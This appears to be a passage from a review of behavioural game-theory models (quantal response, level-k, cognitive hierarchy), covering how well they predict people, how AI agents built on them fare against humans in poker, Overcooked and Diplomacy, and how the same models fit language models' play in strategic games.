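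Goeree and colleagues responded to an early draft of the theorem by restricting how players respond to payoffs, without specifying a formula. Their regular QRE has four conditions:

- Every action has a positive probability.
- Probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs.
- An action becomes more likely if its expected payoff rises and the others stay the same.
- An action with a higher expected payoff is more likely than one with a lower expected payoff.

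These conditions exclude most outcomes of the 320-cent game. If Row plays Top more than half the time, Top must pay more than Bottom, which requires Column to play Left more than 12.5 percent of the time. Column then does better with Right, so Column must play Left less than half the time. Row cannot play Top less than half the time, because Column would then favour Left, which would make Top the better action. The allowed outcomes cover 19 percent of all possible combinations, a simple measure of how restrictive the theory is. The students' choices fall inside this region, and the imagined reversal falls outside it.

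The fourth condition is an assumption about people, and they could violate it for understandable reasons. Goeree and colleagues imagine someone choosing among options worth 1, 2 and 3 who judges the second and third almost exactly but makes large errors about the first. They say she would choose the worst option about half the time. With the variances they give, she would choose it about 26 percent of the time, but she would still almost never choose the middle option. A bidder who knows two licences well and a third badly might behave like this. Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence that people do.

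### Using the same errors in several games

Haile and colleagues think the most promising tests compare behaviour across games, on the assumption that the errors keep the same distribution when the payoffs change. In games with two actions, this implies that players choose an action more often when its payoff advantage is larger. The three versions of Goeree and Holt's game allow a small test of this prediction. The payoff advantages below follow from how often the students in the other role chose each action.

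| Row's prize (cents) | Top's advantage for Row (cents) | Chose Top | Left's advantage for Column (cents) | Chose Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | −4.8 | 8% | 33.6 | 80% |
| 80 | −1.6 | 48% | 1.6 | 48% |
| 320 | 11.2 | 96% | −36.8 | 16% |

The students pass in both roles. With more actions, a researcher can rank them by how much their expected payoffs rose from one game to the other. The action whose payoff rose most must not become less common, nor must the top two combined, and so on down the list. In *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019) developed a statistical test that checks a related condition without requiring a formula for the errors.

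A single λ does less well. Under the logit formula, λ is the log-odds of choosing an action, divided by that action's payoff advantage. For Column players, λ is 0.041 in the 44-cent version and 0.045 in the 320-cent version, almost no change. For Row players, whose own prize changed, it is 0.51 and 0.28. The Row figures are fragile, because if five Column players had chosen Left in the 320-cent version instead of four, Row's λ there would have been 0.13. But other researchers have had similar trouble. Haile and colleagues report that a formal test on auction experiments rejected a fixed distribution of errors, and that several studies found the best-fitting distribution changed as players gained experience. Many papers estimate a new λ for each version of a game, so their good fits do not show that one value would fit every version.

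QRE is therefore testable once the error distribution is held fixed, and its simplest form often fails. A fixed λ can still predict better than the alternatives as a rough average, even if it isn't right for any particular game. Wright and Leyton-Brown's two-parameter model used one λ for all 142 games and was among the best predictors on held-out games.

### Whether a person's level carries over to another game

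If a level measures how deeply someone reasons, a person who reaches level 2 in one game should reach it in similar games, or at least still reason more deeply than people who stopped at level 1. *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2015) tested this with 116 undergraduates at Ohio State University, who each played ten games without learning any results along the way.

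Four of these were undercutting games. In one of them, both players choose a number from 1 to 7. If the opponent chooses 2, 3 or 4, a player wins $10 from them by choosing exactly one less. If the opponent chooses anything above 4, the winning choice is 4. A level-1 player chooses 4, a level-2 player 3 and a level-3 player 2. In equilibrium, both players choose 1.

The other six were guessing games for two players with different ranges and targets. In one, a player guesses between 100 and 500 and tries to match 0.7 times the opponent's guess. The opponent guesses between 300 and 900 and tries to match 1.3 times the player's. A level-1 player expects the opponent to guess 600 on average and chooses 420, a level-2 player chooses 273, and the equilibrium guess is 210.

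Georganas and colleagues assigned each student a level in each game and compared the levels across games. They also compared students in pairs, dividing the number of times the order of their levels reversed between games by the number of times it stayed the same. If levels were random, this ratio would be 1.

| | Same level both times | Expected if levels were random | Reversals of order per non-reversal |
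|---|---|---|---|
| Between undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% | 0.29 |
| Between guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% | 0.89 |
| From undercutting to guessing games | 27.3% | 29.4% | 1.10 |

Students' levels were moderately stable across the undercutting games, where 39 percent had the same level all four times. Across the guessing games, levels were more stable than chance would predict, but the difference, though statistically significant, was too small to be much use. A student's level in one family of games did not usefully predict their level in the other, as the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant. Tests of intelligence, memory and reading emotions from people's eyes mostly did not predict levels either.

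A regulator may only need to know how many people are at each level, not which people they are. That distribution was fairly stable in the undercutting games, where level-1 players made up 28 to 33 percent of the students each time. But in the guessing games, the share assigned to level 0 ranged from under 1 percent to 43 percent.

Some of the instability may come from the way the researchers assigned levels. Only 14 percent of guesses matched the exact prediction of level 1, 2 or 3 or of equilibrium. The researchers used a formula for errors to classify the rest, and it tends to classify random guesses as level 1. Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford had earlier run the same kind of guessing games with people who first had to pass a test on calculating best responses. When Georganas and colleagues analysed those data, a player's level matched between games 42 percent of the time, compared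 with 32 percent by chance. The ranking of players by level also became more stable when the researchers used more games to estimate each level, which did not happen with their own students.

Georganas and colleagues suggest that people have several rules of thumb, and that payoff tables or training in best responses lead them to use level-k reasoning. This fits their results, but they admit that nobody could refute it if it allowed a different rule for every game. Until someone can predict which rule people will use in which game, an adviser who has estimated an opponent's level should use the estimate only in very similar games. There it can be quite informative. In a study of 22 games with mixed equilibria, players' average levels in the first half explained 37 percent of the variation in their levels in the second half.

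### When people respond to the new rules

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised the models governments used to forecast the effects of policy. He argued that a relation fitted under one policy partly reflects what people expected from that policy. When the policy changes, people form new expectations and may choose differently, so the old relation can fail. The Row players' 96 percent rate of choosing Top is such a relation, because it held only for the 320-cent prize.

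A behavioural modeller can reply that she fits λ or τ instead of the frequency of Top. When the prize changes, she puts the new payoffs into the model and keeps the parameter. This works if the parameter describes something the policy doesn't change. But if people weigh the effort of thinking against the reward, as Alaoui and Penta suppose, a policy that raises the stakes will make some of them think further.

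Camerer and colleagues' small experiment with higher stakes supports this, since their estimate of τ about doubled. If τ rose from 1.5 to 3 in the 320-cent game, the cognitive hierarchy's forecast would fall from 89 to 79 percent for Top and from 28 to 10 percent for Left. A designer who raised the stakes but kept the old τ would then expect nearly three times as many people to choose Left as actually did.

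A fixed λ can fail in the opposite direction. With λ at 0.05 for each cent, QRE predicts 82 percent Top in the 320-cent game. If a designer multiplied every payoff by ten and kept the same λ, the prediction would fall to 55 percent, close to equilibrium, because the errors would stay the same size in cents while the payoffs grew. Goeree and colleagues cite an experiment by Laury and Holt in which payoffs rose from several dollars to several hundred and choices did not become less variable. A formula that makes each action's probability proportional to a power of its expected payoff fitted those choices better, and its predictions do not change when every payoff is multiplied by ten. The designer cannot tell from data collected at one scale which formula will hold at another, so she needs experiments at several scales.

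Behaviour can also change when people learn whom they are playing. Georganas and colleagues had each student choose against a random opponent, the student with the best total test score and the student with the worst. In the undercutting games, students made more equilibrium choices and fewer level-1 and level-2 choices against the best scorer, and their levels against the best and worst scorers differed significantly. In the guessing games they showed no systematic adjustment, and neither levels nor test scores predicted who would adjust. A distribution of levels measured among anonymous strangers may therefore be wrong for an auction where everyone knows that one bidder has hired game theorists.

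Lucas's argument depends on people reconsidering their choices when the rules change, and sometimes they don't. Georganas and colleagues changed the payoff rule of a guessing game so that some guesses were best whatever the opponent did. The overall pattern of guesses did not change significantly, and very few students chose one of the best guesses. A forecast derived from rationality would have been for a large shift. Lucas's critique is a good reason to distrust a parameter measured under only one set of rules, but it doesn't show that a normative model will do better when the rules change.

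The most direct remedy is to try the new rules on a random sample of participants. *Estimating the Preferences of Imperfectly Rational Agents* (Chui, 2023) points out that such trials can need many participants for each set of rules. A model can compare many sets of rules using the same data, but the comparisons are only as accurate as the model's description of behaviour.

### Inferring payoffs and reasoning together

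A regulator also cannot easily infer from earlier bids what a licence is worth to each bidder, because those bids depend on both what the bidders wanted and how they reasoned.

Suppose an analyst knows everything about the 320-cent game except Row's prize at Top-Left. She sees that 96 percent of Row players choose Top and 16 percent of Column players choose Left. The prize she infers from these choices depends on the model she assumes.

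| Assumed model | Inferred prize (cents) |
|---|---|
| Row players at level 1, with λ = 0.05 | 207 |
| Nash equilibrium, using Column's choices | 250 |
| Row players who know how often Column plays Left, with λ = 0.05 | 647 |

The true prize is 320. The level-1 model would recover it with λ at 0.0265, and the third model with λ at 0.28, but the analyst cannot tell from the choices in this one game which is right. If she allows any distribution of errors, the theorem in Haile and colleagues' paper implies that a single game contains no information about the payoffs.

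Chui, Hartline and Wright (2023), in *Non-Strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)*, tested whether an analyst could recover a hidden value and the behavioural parameters from the same choices. In their main experiment, 185 people on Mechanical Turk each played 24 symmetric games with three actions per player and random payoffs between 0 and 100. Afterwards, they divided each payoff into a quantity of an imaginary good and a payment, using a value per unit that they did not give the models. With a value of 10, for example, a payoff of 70 could be three units and a payment of 40. The players saw only the 70, so they could not miscalculate it.

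The payments were needed to separate λ from the value a player places on each unit. If one action gives three more units than another, a player with λ = 0.1 who values each unit at 10 will choose it 95 percent of the time, and so will a player with λ = 0.05 who values each unit at 20. If the action also costs 20 more, the first player chooses it 73 percent of the time and the second 88 percent, so an analyst can tell them apart. When Chui and colleagues left out the payments, their best model estimated a true value of 5 as about 54 on average.

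They repeated the exercise with five true values and 25 random divisions of the payoffs for each. They also fitted the models to half the games and predicted players' average payoff in the other half. The errors are percentages of the true figure.

| Model | Error in value, true value 5 | Error in value, true value 80 | Error in predicted earnings, true value 5 | Error in predicted earnings, true value 80 |
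|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 1,041% | 20% | 1,681% | 30% |
| QRE | 14% | 10% | 24% | 12% |
| Poisson quantal cognitive hierarchy, random level 0 | 193% | 8% | 586% | 11% |
| Poisson quantal cognitive hierarchy, richer level 0 | 6% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Richer level 0 alone | 13% | 12% | 56% | 18% |

Nash equilibrium did worst at both tasks. The most accurate model had level-0 players who mixed several simple habits, such as favouring the action with the highest possible payoff or the fairest outcome, and who made small mistakes more often than large ones. If level-0 players are assumed to choose at random, their choices can't be used to estimate what they want, so a model that assigns many people to that group loses much of the data. Replacing random level-0 play with simple habits improved the estimates more than the choice between QRE and the cognitive hierarchy did.

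The poor result for Nash equilibrium has more to do with how it treats mistakes than with what it assumes about beliefs. Chui and colleagues represented it by setting λ so high that players almost never made mistakes. Their QRE players held the same accurate beliefs and differed only in that λ was fitted to the data. When the researchers added a share of players with the richer level-0 habits to Nash equilibrium, its estimate came within 10 percent of the true value 69 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. The test was easier than most real problems, because everyone had the same value for the good and the researchers knew the payments exactly.

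Normative models also depend on measured payoffs. An analyst free to choose the payoffs can make the Nash equilibrium fit perfectly, as Haile and colleagues did with QRE. If Row valued Top-Left at 250 cents and Column valued Bottom-Left at 1,000, the equilibrium of the 320-cent game would be exactly 96 percent Top and 16 percent Left. Experimenters prevent this by paying known amounts and assuming players care only about the money.

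Even then, they have to decide how much the money is worth to the players. If Row's satisfaction grows with the square root of her payment, a common way to model risk aversion, the equilibrium rate for Left is 18 percent instead of 12.5. The students' 16 percent lies between the two, so nobody can say how well equilibrium predicted Column's choices without knowing how Row players felt about risk. Outside the laboratory, a regulator who refuses to fit λ or τ still has to estimate what the bidders want, and estimating that from their past bids requires a model of how they reasoned when bidding.

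## Which models lead to better decisions against real opponents

A model can predict an opponent badly and still lead to a good decision. In the 320-cent game, the equilibrium forecast of Row was badly wrong, but the equilibrium strategy would still have earned Column almost as much as the best response. A fairly accurate model can also lead to a bad decision if its errors concern the actions the player ends up choosing. An adviser should therefore judge a model by what her client earns from acting on it. Researchers have tested models this way by building computer agents on different models and having them play against people.

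### Poker without a model of the opponent

Poker provides the best evidence that a player can succeed without studying how opponents reason. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* describes Pluribus, a 2019 program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself and did not adapt its strategy to the people at the table.

Carnegie Mellon University, whose researchers developed Pluribus with Facebook, reports that 13 professionals played 10,000 hands against it in the main experiment, five at a time. Each had won more than $1 million at poker, and they shared $50,000 according to their results. They knew each player's alias, so they could look for habits to exploit.

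Pluribus won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Facebook put this at about $5 a hand if each chip were worth a dollar. The standard error was 0.025 big blinds, so a program with no advantage would have done this well about 3 percent of the time. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em* reports a margin of 0.032 big blinds per hand when one professional faced five copies of Pluribus.

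Theory did not guarantee this result, because the maximin guarantee covers only two-player zero-sum games. With six players, even an exact equilibrium strategy can lose money if the others happen to depart from equilibrium in ways that combine against it. Nobody tested a version of Pluribus that modelled the professionals, so the experiment doesn't show that such a model would have been useless. Weaker players make larger and more regular mistakes, so a model of them would give Pluribus more to exploit.

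### Cooperation in a shared kitchen

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, argued that agents like Pluribus succeed with people because their games are competitive. An agent in a zero-sum game can safely expect perfect play, because an opponent's mistakes can't reduce the payoff it has guaranteed itself. For example, an action that guarantees the agent 3 points against a perfect opponent might earn it 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. Expecting perfect play is dangerous when two players share the same payoff, because the agent might choose an action that gives both players 8 if its partner responds perfectly but only 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

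Carroll and colleagues tested this idea in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks earn 20 points each time they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and deliver it. For each of five kitchens, the researchers recorded about 16 games between people and trained a neural network to imitate the players in half of those games. They then trained an agent to score as highly as possible with this imitation as its partner. Other agents trained only with copies of themselves or with a population of similar agents.

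Sixty people recruited on Mechanical Turk then each played in all five kitchens with only one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than its rivals in three kitchens and about as well as the better rival in the other two. Overall, its advantage over each rival was statistically significant. In some cases, a person and this agent outscored two people playing together. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the agent did less well in two of the kitchens because the human model was inaccurate there.

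The agents that trained with their copies had learned rigid habits. In a kitchen with two pots, the agent used only one of them. It waited for the person to deliver the soup from that pot while the person was busy filling the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents usually acted as if traffic would go in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. These habits worked well between copies, but as in the stag hunt, rationality alone doesn't determine how a stranger will expect them to play.

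An agent trained with an imitation of people also meets a wider variety of situations, which might explain its success even if the imitation is inaccurate. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but could not rule it out. A later paper, *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), gives the explanation some support. It tested four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only one agent beat the average score that people reached with an expert human partner, and the difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.045). That agent had trained with artificial partners that followed deliberately different conventions.

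Training an agent with varied partners helps only if some of them want what real partners want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and makes only tomato soup, even though onion soup scores better. An agent trained with many kinds of high-scoring partners ignored the person's plan and helped make mixed soups that were worth nothing. Designers who train agents without human data therefore still have to guess what people will prefer, and watching people is the easiest way to find out.

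### Imitating people or responding to them

Once researchers have a fitted model of people, they can build an agent that copies it or one that plays a best response to it. The best response seems obviously better, since Kadane and Larkey would recommend it. *Modeling how Humans Reason about Others with Partial Information* (Ficici and Pfeffer, 2008) compared the two in a negotiation game, with a surprising result.

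In a game studied by Ficici and Pfeffer, three players need coloured chips to move across a board towards a goal. Two of them, the proposers, each offer to exchange chips with the third, the responder, who can accept one offer or neither. Ficici and Pfeffer fitted three models of the proposers to games played by 69 people. The first assumed that proposers ignore the other players, the second that they predict whether the responder will accept, and the third that they also predict the rival proposer's offer. The third model, the most complex, fitted best.

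The researchers built two agents from each model. The imitator made the offer that a person was most likely to make, according to the model. The best-response agent used the model to predict its rival's behaviour and a separate fitted model to predict the responder's, then chose the offer with the highest expected gain for itself. The researchers tested all six agents with 59 new people in 45 starting positions. The table gives each agent's total gain in points. People who played the same role from the same positions gained 1,693.

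| Proposers in the model | Imitator | Best-response agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the others | 574 | 1,427 |
| Predict the responder | 1,325 | 1,575 |
| Predict the responder and the rival | 1,739 | 1,531 |

The imitators improved as their models fitted better, and the best one did slightly better than people. None of the best-response agents matched it. Their model of the responder was fitted to the first group of people, and it overestimated how acceptable greedy offers would be to the second group. The best imitator had about 26 of its 45 offers accepted, compared with 15 for the most successful best-response agent. Ficici and Pfeffer chose starting positions in which the agents would behave differently and reported no statistical test of these totals, so the ranking of the top agents is uncertain.

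Best-response agents are generally prone to this kind of failure because they choose the option their model rates most highly, which is often one that the model overrates. An imitator instead repeats offers made by people who had experience of what others accept. Carroll and colleagues saw an extreme case when they gave a planning program a slightly inaccurate model of its partner. The program got stuck in loops and sometimes did much worse than one that assumed a perfect partner, although it did well when it had the exact model.

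### Planning that stays close to human play

Diplomacy combines the problems of poker and Overcooked. Seven players move armies simultaneously around a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centres. Only one can win outright, but a player can hardly make progress without support from others. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they can signal their intentions only through their moves. A program called DORA, which trained only with copies of itself, reached a superhuman level in a two-player version, but in the full game it played badly with anyone except those copies.

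Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, proposed a method called piKL that penalises a player for departing from human behaviour. A neural network first learns from human games how likely people are to make each move *a* in a given position. If τ(*a*) is that probability and *u*(*a*) is the move's expected payoff, the agent chooses its own probabilities π to maximise

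Σ π(*a*)*u*(*a*) − *c* Σ π(*a*) log(π(*a*)/τ(*a*)).

The number *c* sets the strength of the penalty. Evans and Prokopenko derived quantal response from this formula, with *c* = 1/β. Jacob and colleagues measured the default distribution, which Evans and Prokopenko had to assume. By the same derivation, π(*a*) is proportional to τ(*a*)e^(*u*(*a*)/*c*).

Suppose people choose one move 80 percent of the time and another 20 percent, but the rarer move is worth 0.1 more. With *c* = 1, the agent chooses the rarer move 22 percent of the time, close to the human rate. With *c* = 0.1 it does so 40 percent of the time, and with *c* = 0.01 almost always.

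All the players in the calculation follow this rule, so the agent plans against opponents who play roughly like humans and make roughly sensible choices. With *c* = 0.1, the method predicted human moves in Diplomacy as accurately as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as high. With *c* = 0.001, it scored about 5 percent more than planning without a penalty and predicted human moves better. In chess and Go, planning with a similar penalty predicted human moves slightly better than imitation and won more than 85 percent of games against the imitation model. Strong players plan ahead, and a network that only copies their moves misses some of that planning.

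Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, used the method to train an agent called Diplodocus. It allows for several types of player with different values of *c* but uses a low value when choosing its own moves, so it models others as playing more like typical people than it does itself. They entered two versions in a tournament with 62 people, along with DORA and BRBot, an agent trained as a best response to an imitation of human play. Each agent played 50 games, each against six people who knew that one player was a program but not which one. They also tested the agents in a pool of other programs. Each game has seven players, so the average score is about 14 percent.

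| Agent | Average score against people | Average score in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, stronger penalty in training | 27% | 28% |
| Diplodocus, weaker penalty in training | 26% | 29% |
| BRBot | 23% | 18% |
| DORA | 13% | 13% |

The standard errors were 3 or 4 points in the tournament and 1 point in the pool. Training only with copies clearly did worse than training with human data. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament alone doesn't clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot, though the pool does. They think BRBot overfitted to its model of human players, which made serious mistakes more often than people do. Ficici and Pfeffer's best-response agents had a similar weakness, since they relied on responders accepting bad offers.

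In the full game, players also negotiate in words. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), combined planning with a language model in an agent called Cicero. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 percent of those who played more than one game. This result doesn't show how much of Cicero's success came from planning and how much from conversation. But the conversation required human data, because agents trained only with one another would have no reason to develop English.

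### Guarding targets against people

A guard planning patrols faces human attackers who may make predictable mistakes, but who gain whenever the guard misjudges them. Suppose the guard has one patrol for two targets, worth 3 and 1. An attacker who hits an unguarded target gains its value and the guard loses the same amount, but an attacker who hits a guarded target gains nothing. The attacker knows how likely the patrol is to be at each target, but not where it is today.

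If the patrol guards the larger target with probability *x*, an attack there gains 3(1 − *x*) on average, and an attack on the smaller target gains *x*. These are equal at *x* = 3/4. The defender then expects to lose 0.75 whichever target the attacker chooses, and any other value of *x* gives a larger worst-case expected loss.

Now suppose a researcher has fitted a quantal response model with λ = 1 to earlier attacks. If the attacker behaves as this model predicts, the defender does best to guard the larger target 88 percent of the time. The attacker would then do best to always choose the smaller target, but he still attacks the larger one 37 percent of the time and usually finds it guarded, so the defender's expected loss falls to 0.69. If the attacker is instead perfectly rational, he always attacks the smaller target and her expected loss rises to 0.88.

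Milind Tambe's research group has compared such patrols in laboratory games with people as attackers. The group's early schedules, which police at Los Angeles International Airport began to use in 2007, assumed a rational attacker. In 2011, Rong Yang, Tambe and colleagues reported that patrols planned against a fitted quantal response model did better than patrols that assumed rationality. A year later, James Pita and colleagues beat the quantal response patrols with a method that fitted no model of the attacker and instead limited how much the defender could lose when the attacker made mistakes. In 2013, Thanh Nguyen and colleagues beat that method with a fitted model in which attackers give their own weights to the rewards, penalties and patrol probabilities. Whether fitting a model led to better patrols than this unfitted method thus depended on which model the defender used.

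Repeated play is harder for fitted models because attackers respond to experience. Debarun Kar and colleagues ran games over several weeks and reported in 2015 that a model did better if it accounted for attackers adapting to their earlier successes and failures. Field results are harder to interpret because nobody sees the attacks that would have happened under a different patrol.

### How much to rely on the fitted model

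The defender doesn't have to choose between trusting the fitted model completely and ignoring it. Restricted Nash response, which Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling introduced for poker in 2007, assumes that the opponent behaves as fitted with probability *w* and is otherwise free to do anything. In a zero-sum game, the player chooses the strategy π that maximises

*w* × (payoff of π against the fitted opponent) + (1 − *w*) × (payoff of π against its worst opponent).

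The formula gives the maximin strategy at *w* = 0 and a best response to the fitted model at *w* = 1. The defender can use the same formula to choose her patrol, assuming the attacker reacts to each patrol as the fitted quantal response model predicts.

| Weight on the fitted model, *w* | Patrol at the larger target | Loss if the fit is right | Loss if the attacker is rational |
|---|---|---|---|
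| 0.5 or less | 75% | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 0.75 | 83.5% | 0.694 | 0.835 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.686 | 0.881 |

Compared with the maximin patrol, a defender who fully trusts the fitted model gains 0.064 if it is right and loses 0.131 if the attacker is rational. If those are the only two possibilities, she should prefer full trust only when she is at least 67 percent sure of the fit. The compromise in the middle row gains 0.056 and risks losing 0.085, so it keeps most of the benefit with about two thirds of the risk. This is typical, since a player who stops slightly short of a best response usually gives up little and becomes noticeably less exploitable.

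Restricted Nash response and piKL protect against different dangers. Staying close to human play helps an agent whose partners might not understand it, but it doesn't stop an opponent from exploiting habits that people share. To prevent that, the agent can stay close to an equilibrium strategy. Jacob and colleagues cite 2019 work by Gabriele Farina and others that uses the same kind of penalty with an equilibrium strategy in place of τ.

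Ideas from fitted models can also make an agent less exploitable without data on its opponents. *Game of Thoughts* (Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) tested the language model Llama-2-70B on several games, including auctions and a contest over dividing resources between battlefields. When the language model simply chose an action, its strategies were easy to exploit. The researchers then told it what its opponent was likely to do, asked for replies, kept those that did best in simulations, and repeated the process against the new strategies. This procedure, which resembles level-k reasoning, produced stronger and less exploitable strategies. The researchers compared the strategies with one another, not with human play, and the language model dated from 2023, so the result is better evidence for the procedure than for how current language models play.

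How much an adviser should rely on a fitted model therefore depends on what the other side will do if the model is wrong. A bidder in a single sealed auction can rely on it heavily, because her rivals will not see her strategy before they bid. A tax authority that publishes its audit rules and keeps them for years should stay closer to equilibrium, because taxpayers have time to find any weakness. In a cooperative task, nobody is trying to exploit the agent, and the main danger is that its partner expects it to act differently. Even a crude model of people is useful in that case, provided the agent doesn't depend on details the model may have got wrong.

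## What happens when models of human reasoning are fitted to language models

An adviser whose opponent is a language model can easily gather data by giving it the same game hundreds of times. She still needs a model of reasoning to predict its play in a new game, and researchers designed the available ones for people. Language models learn from human text, so they may have picked up human habits of play. But developers also train them to solve problems, and they have no obvious equivalent of the limited working memory that Camerer and colleagues used to justify their Poisson distribution. Several groups have now estimated levels, τ and λ for language models as they would for students.

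### Estimated levels and what they measure

*CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) fitted level-k and the Poisson cognitive hierarchy to six language models, most of them released in 2024. Pairs of language models played 15 games for 30 rounds each. Four were classics such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and 11 had random payoffs.

The mean levels, estimated by maximum likelihood, ranged from 0.66 to 1.13 under level-k and from 0.44 to 1.25 under the cognitive hierarchy. Other researchers have reported similar numbers for people, though in different games. The two models rank the systems differently. Llama 3.1 70B has the highest mean under level-k, at 1.13, but its mean under the cognitive hierarchy is 0.75, well below GPT-4o's 1.25.

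Liu and colleagues found that a language model's level hardly varied with its opponent, and they take this as a sign that the measure is robust. In the basic version of the experiment, this result was almost inevitable, because the prompt listed the payoffs and the round number but gave no information about the opponent or its earlier moves.

When the prompt included the history of play, the estimates rose for all six systems. DeepSeek-V3's rose most, from 0.66 to 1.46 under level-k. But level-k describes a first encounter and doesn't account for history. A language model that noticed its opponent's most frequent action and responded to it might be classified as a level-2 player without taking a second step of reasoning. Letting each system discuss the game with another copy of itself before playing lowered the estimates for five of the six, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the discussion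 made them more cooperative. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players above level 0 defect unless they make an error, so a system that becomes more willing to cooperate gets a lower level however carefully it reasons.

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, ran a broader study of 22 language models from 2024 and early 2025 on 13 games. They used truncated QRE, a relative of the quantal cognitive hierarchy. In truncated QRE, a player who takes *k* steps of reasoning has precision γ*k*, so players who think further also choose more precisely. γ is supposed to absorb the influence of the setting, so that τ, the average number of steps, measures only depth of reasoning. The researchers had each language model play each game 30 times and fitted both parameters separately for every game.

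OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, all with reasoning on, most often had the highest τ. None of them had the highest τ in every game, and o1's estimates ranged from 0.07 in one game to 4.74 in another. Georganas and colleagues found that a student's level in one family of games did not predict their level in another, and the same seems to be true of language models.

In games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, the estimate of τ only restates how often the language model defected. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. If γ is large, everyone who takes at least one step of reasoning therefore defects, and the share e^(−τ) who take none split evenly between defecting and cooperating. The predicted rate of defection is then 1 − e^(−τ)/2. A language model that defects 17 times in 30 gets a τ of 0.143, and one that defects 16 times gets 0.069. These are exactly the published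 estimates for o1 in two of the three games of this type. A smaller γ combined with a larger τ would fit the same choices equally well, so the data cannot separate depth of reasoning from sensitivity to payoffs.

The highest estimates are also doubtful. In one game of incomplete information, six of the 22 language models share a τ of exactly 4.225, as one would expect if all six made the same choice every time. The fit to thirty identical choices keeps improving as τ grows, so no finite value is best, and the published number depends on where the search stopped.

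Jia and colleagues compared language models with people in only one game, where 17 combinations of language model and prompt scored above the human average. Asking the models to think step by step raised some models' scores and lowered others. In the basic competitive game, Claude 3 Opus's score rose from 1.1 to 4.3, while GPT-4o's fell from 1.5 to 0.5.

### Guessing games and their variants

The guessing game separates the steps more clearly because each leads to a different number. In *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Kader and Lee (2025) collected 100 answers from each of six language models. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash answered without a reasoning mode enabled. The other three were o1-preview from September 2024, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking from December 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 from May 2025. Kader and Lee took their human data from earlier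 experiments, including Nagel's.

The table gives estimates of τ for the guessing game with 11 players, the same game with two players, and two other games described below. The researchers did not run GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash in the game with unequal ranges because both failed a test on calculating best responses.

| Estimated τ | Multiplier 2/3 | Multiplier 4/3 | Multiplier 2/3, two players | Unequal ranges | Money request |
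|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.00 | 0.87 | – | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 0.00 | 1.17 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | 0.00 |
| o1-preview | 4.42 | 0.95 | 7.09 | 2.84 | 1.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning on | 4.00 | 0.00 | 2.33 | 1.94 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 | 0.00 | 1.86 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 1.78 | 3.14 |

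In the standard game with a multiplier of 2/3, the systems with reasoning on appear to reason far more deeply than people. But the estimate of zero for people is unreliable, because it would mean that Nagel's players picked at random, when almost half of their guesses fell near one or two steps of reasoning. Matching the model's average guess to theirs, as Camerer and colleagues did with other data, gives a τ of about 1.1. The language models' lead is therefore smaller than in the table, but they still lead. Kader and Lee also compared the raw guesses and found that all three systems with reasoning on made guesses closer to equilibrium than people's.

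With a multiplier of 4/3, the logic is the same except that each step raises the guess instead of lowering it, and in equilibrium everyone chooses 100. The estimated τ fell to zero for five of the six language models and from 4.42 to 0.95 for o1-preview. Kader and Lee think the likely cause is training, because most writing about the game describes versions in which guesses go down. If so, the models' performance in the standard version is partly recall. Predictions for this version based on τ fitted to the standard one would be badly wrong for every model except perhaps Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose estimate was already low.

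Recall can't be the whole explanation, because the systems with reasoning on also did well in a less familiar game, the two-person guessing game with different ranges and targets that Georganas and colleagues used. The estimate was 2.84 for o1-preview, 1.78 for people and 0.69 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The confidence intervals for o1-preview (1.8 to 4.1) and people (0.8 to 3.0) overlap widely, so this is better evidence that o1-preview did as well as people than that it did better.

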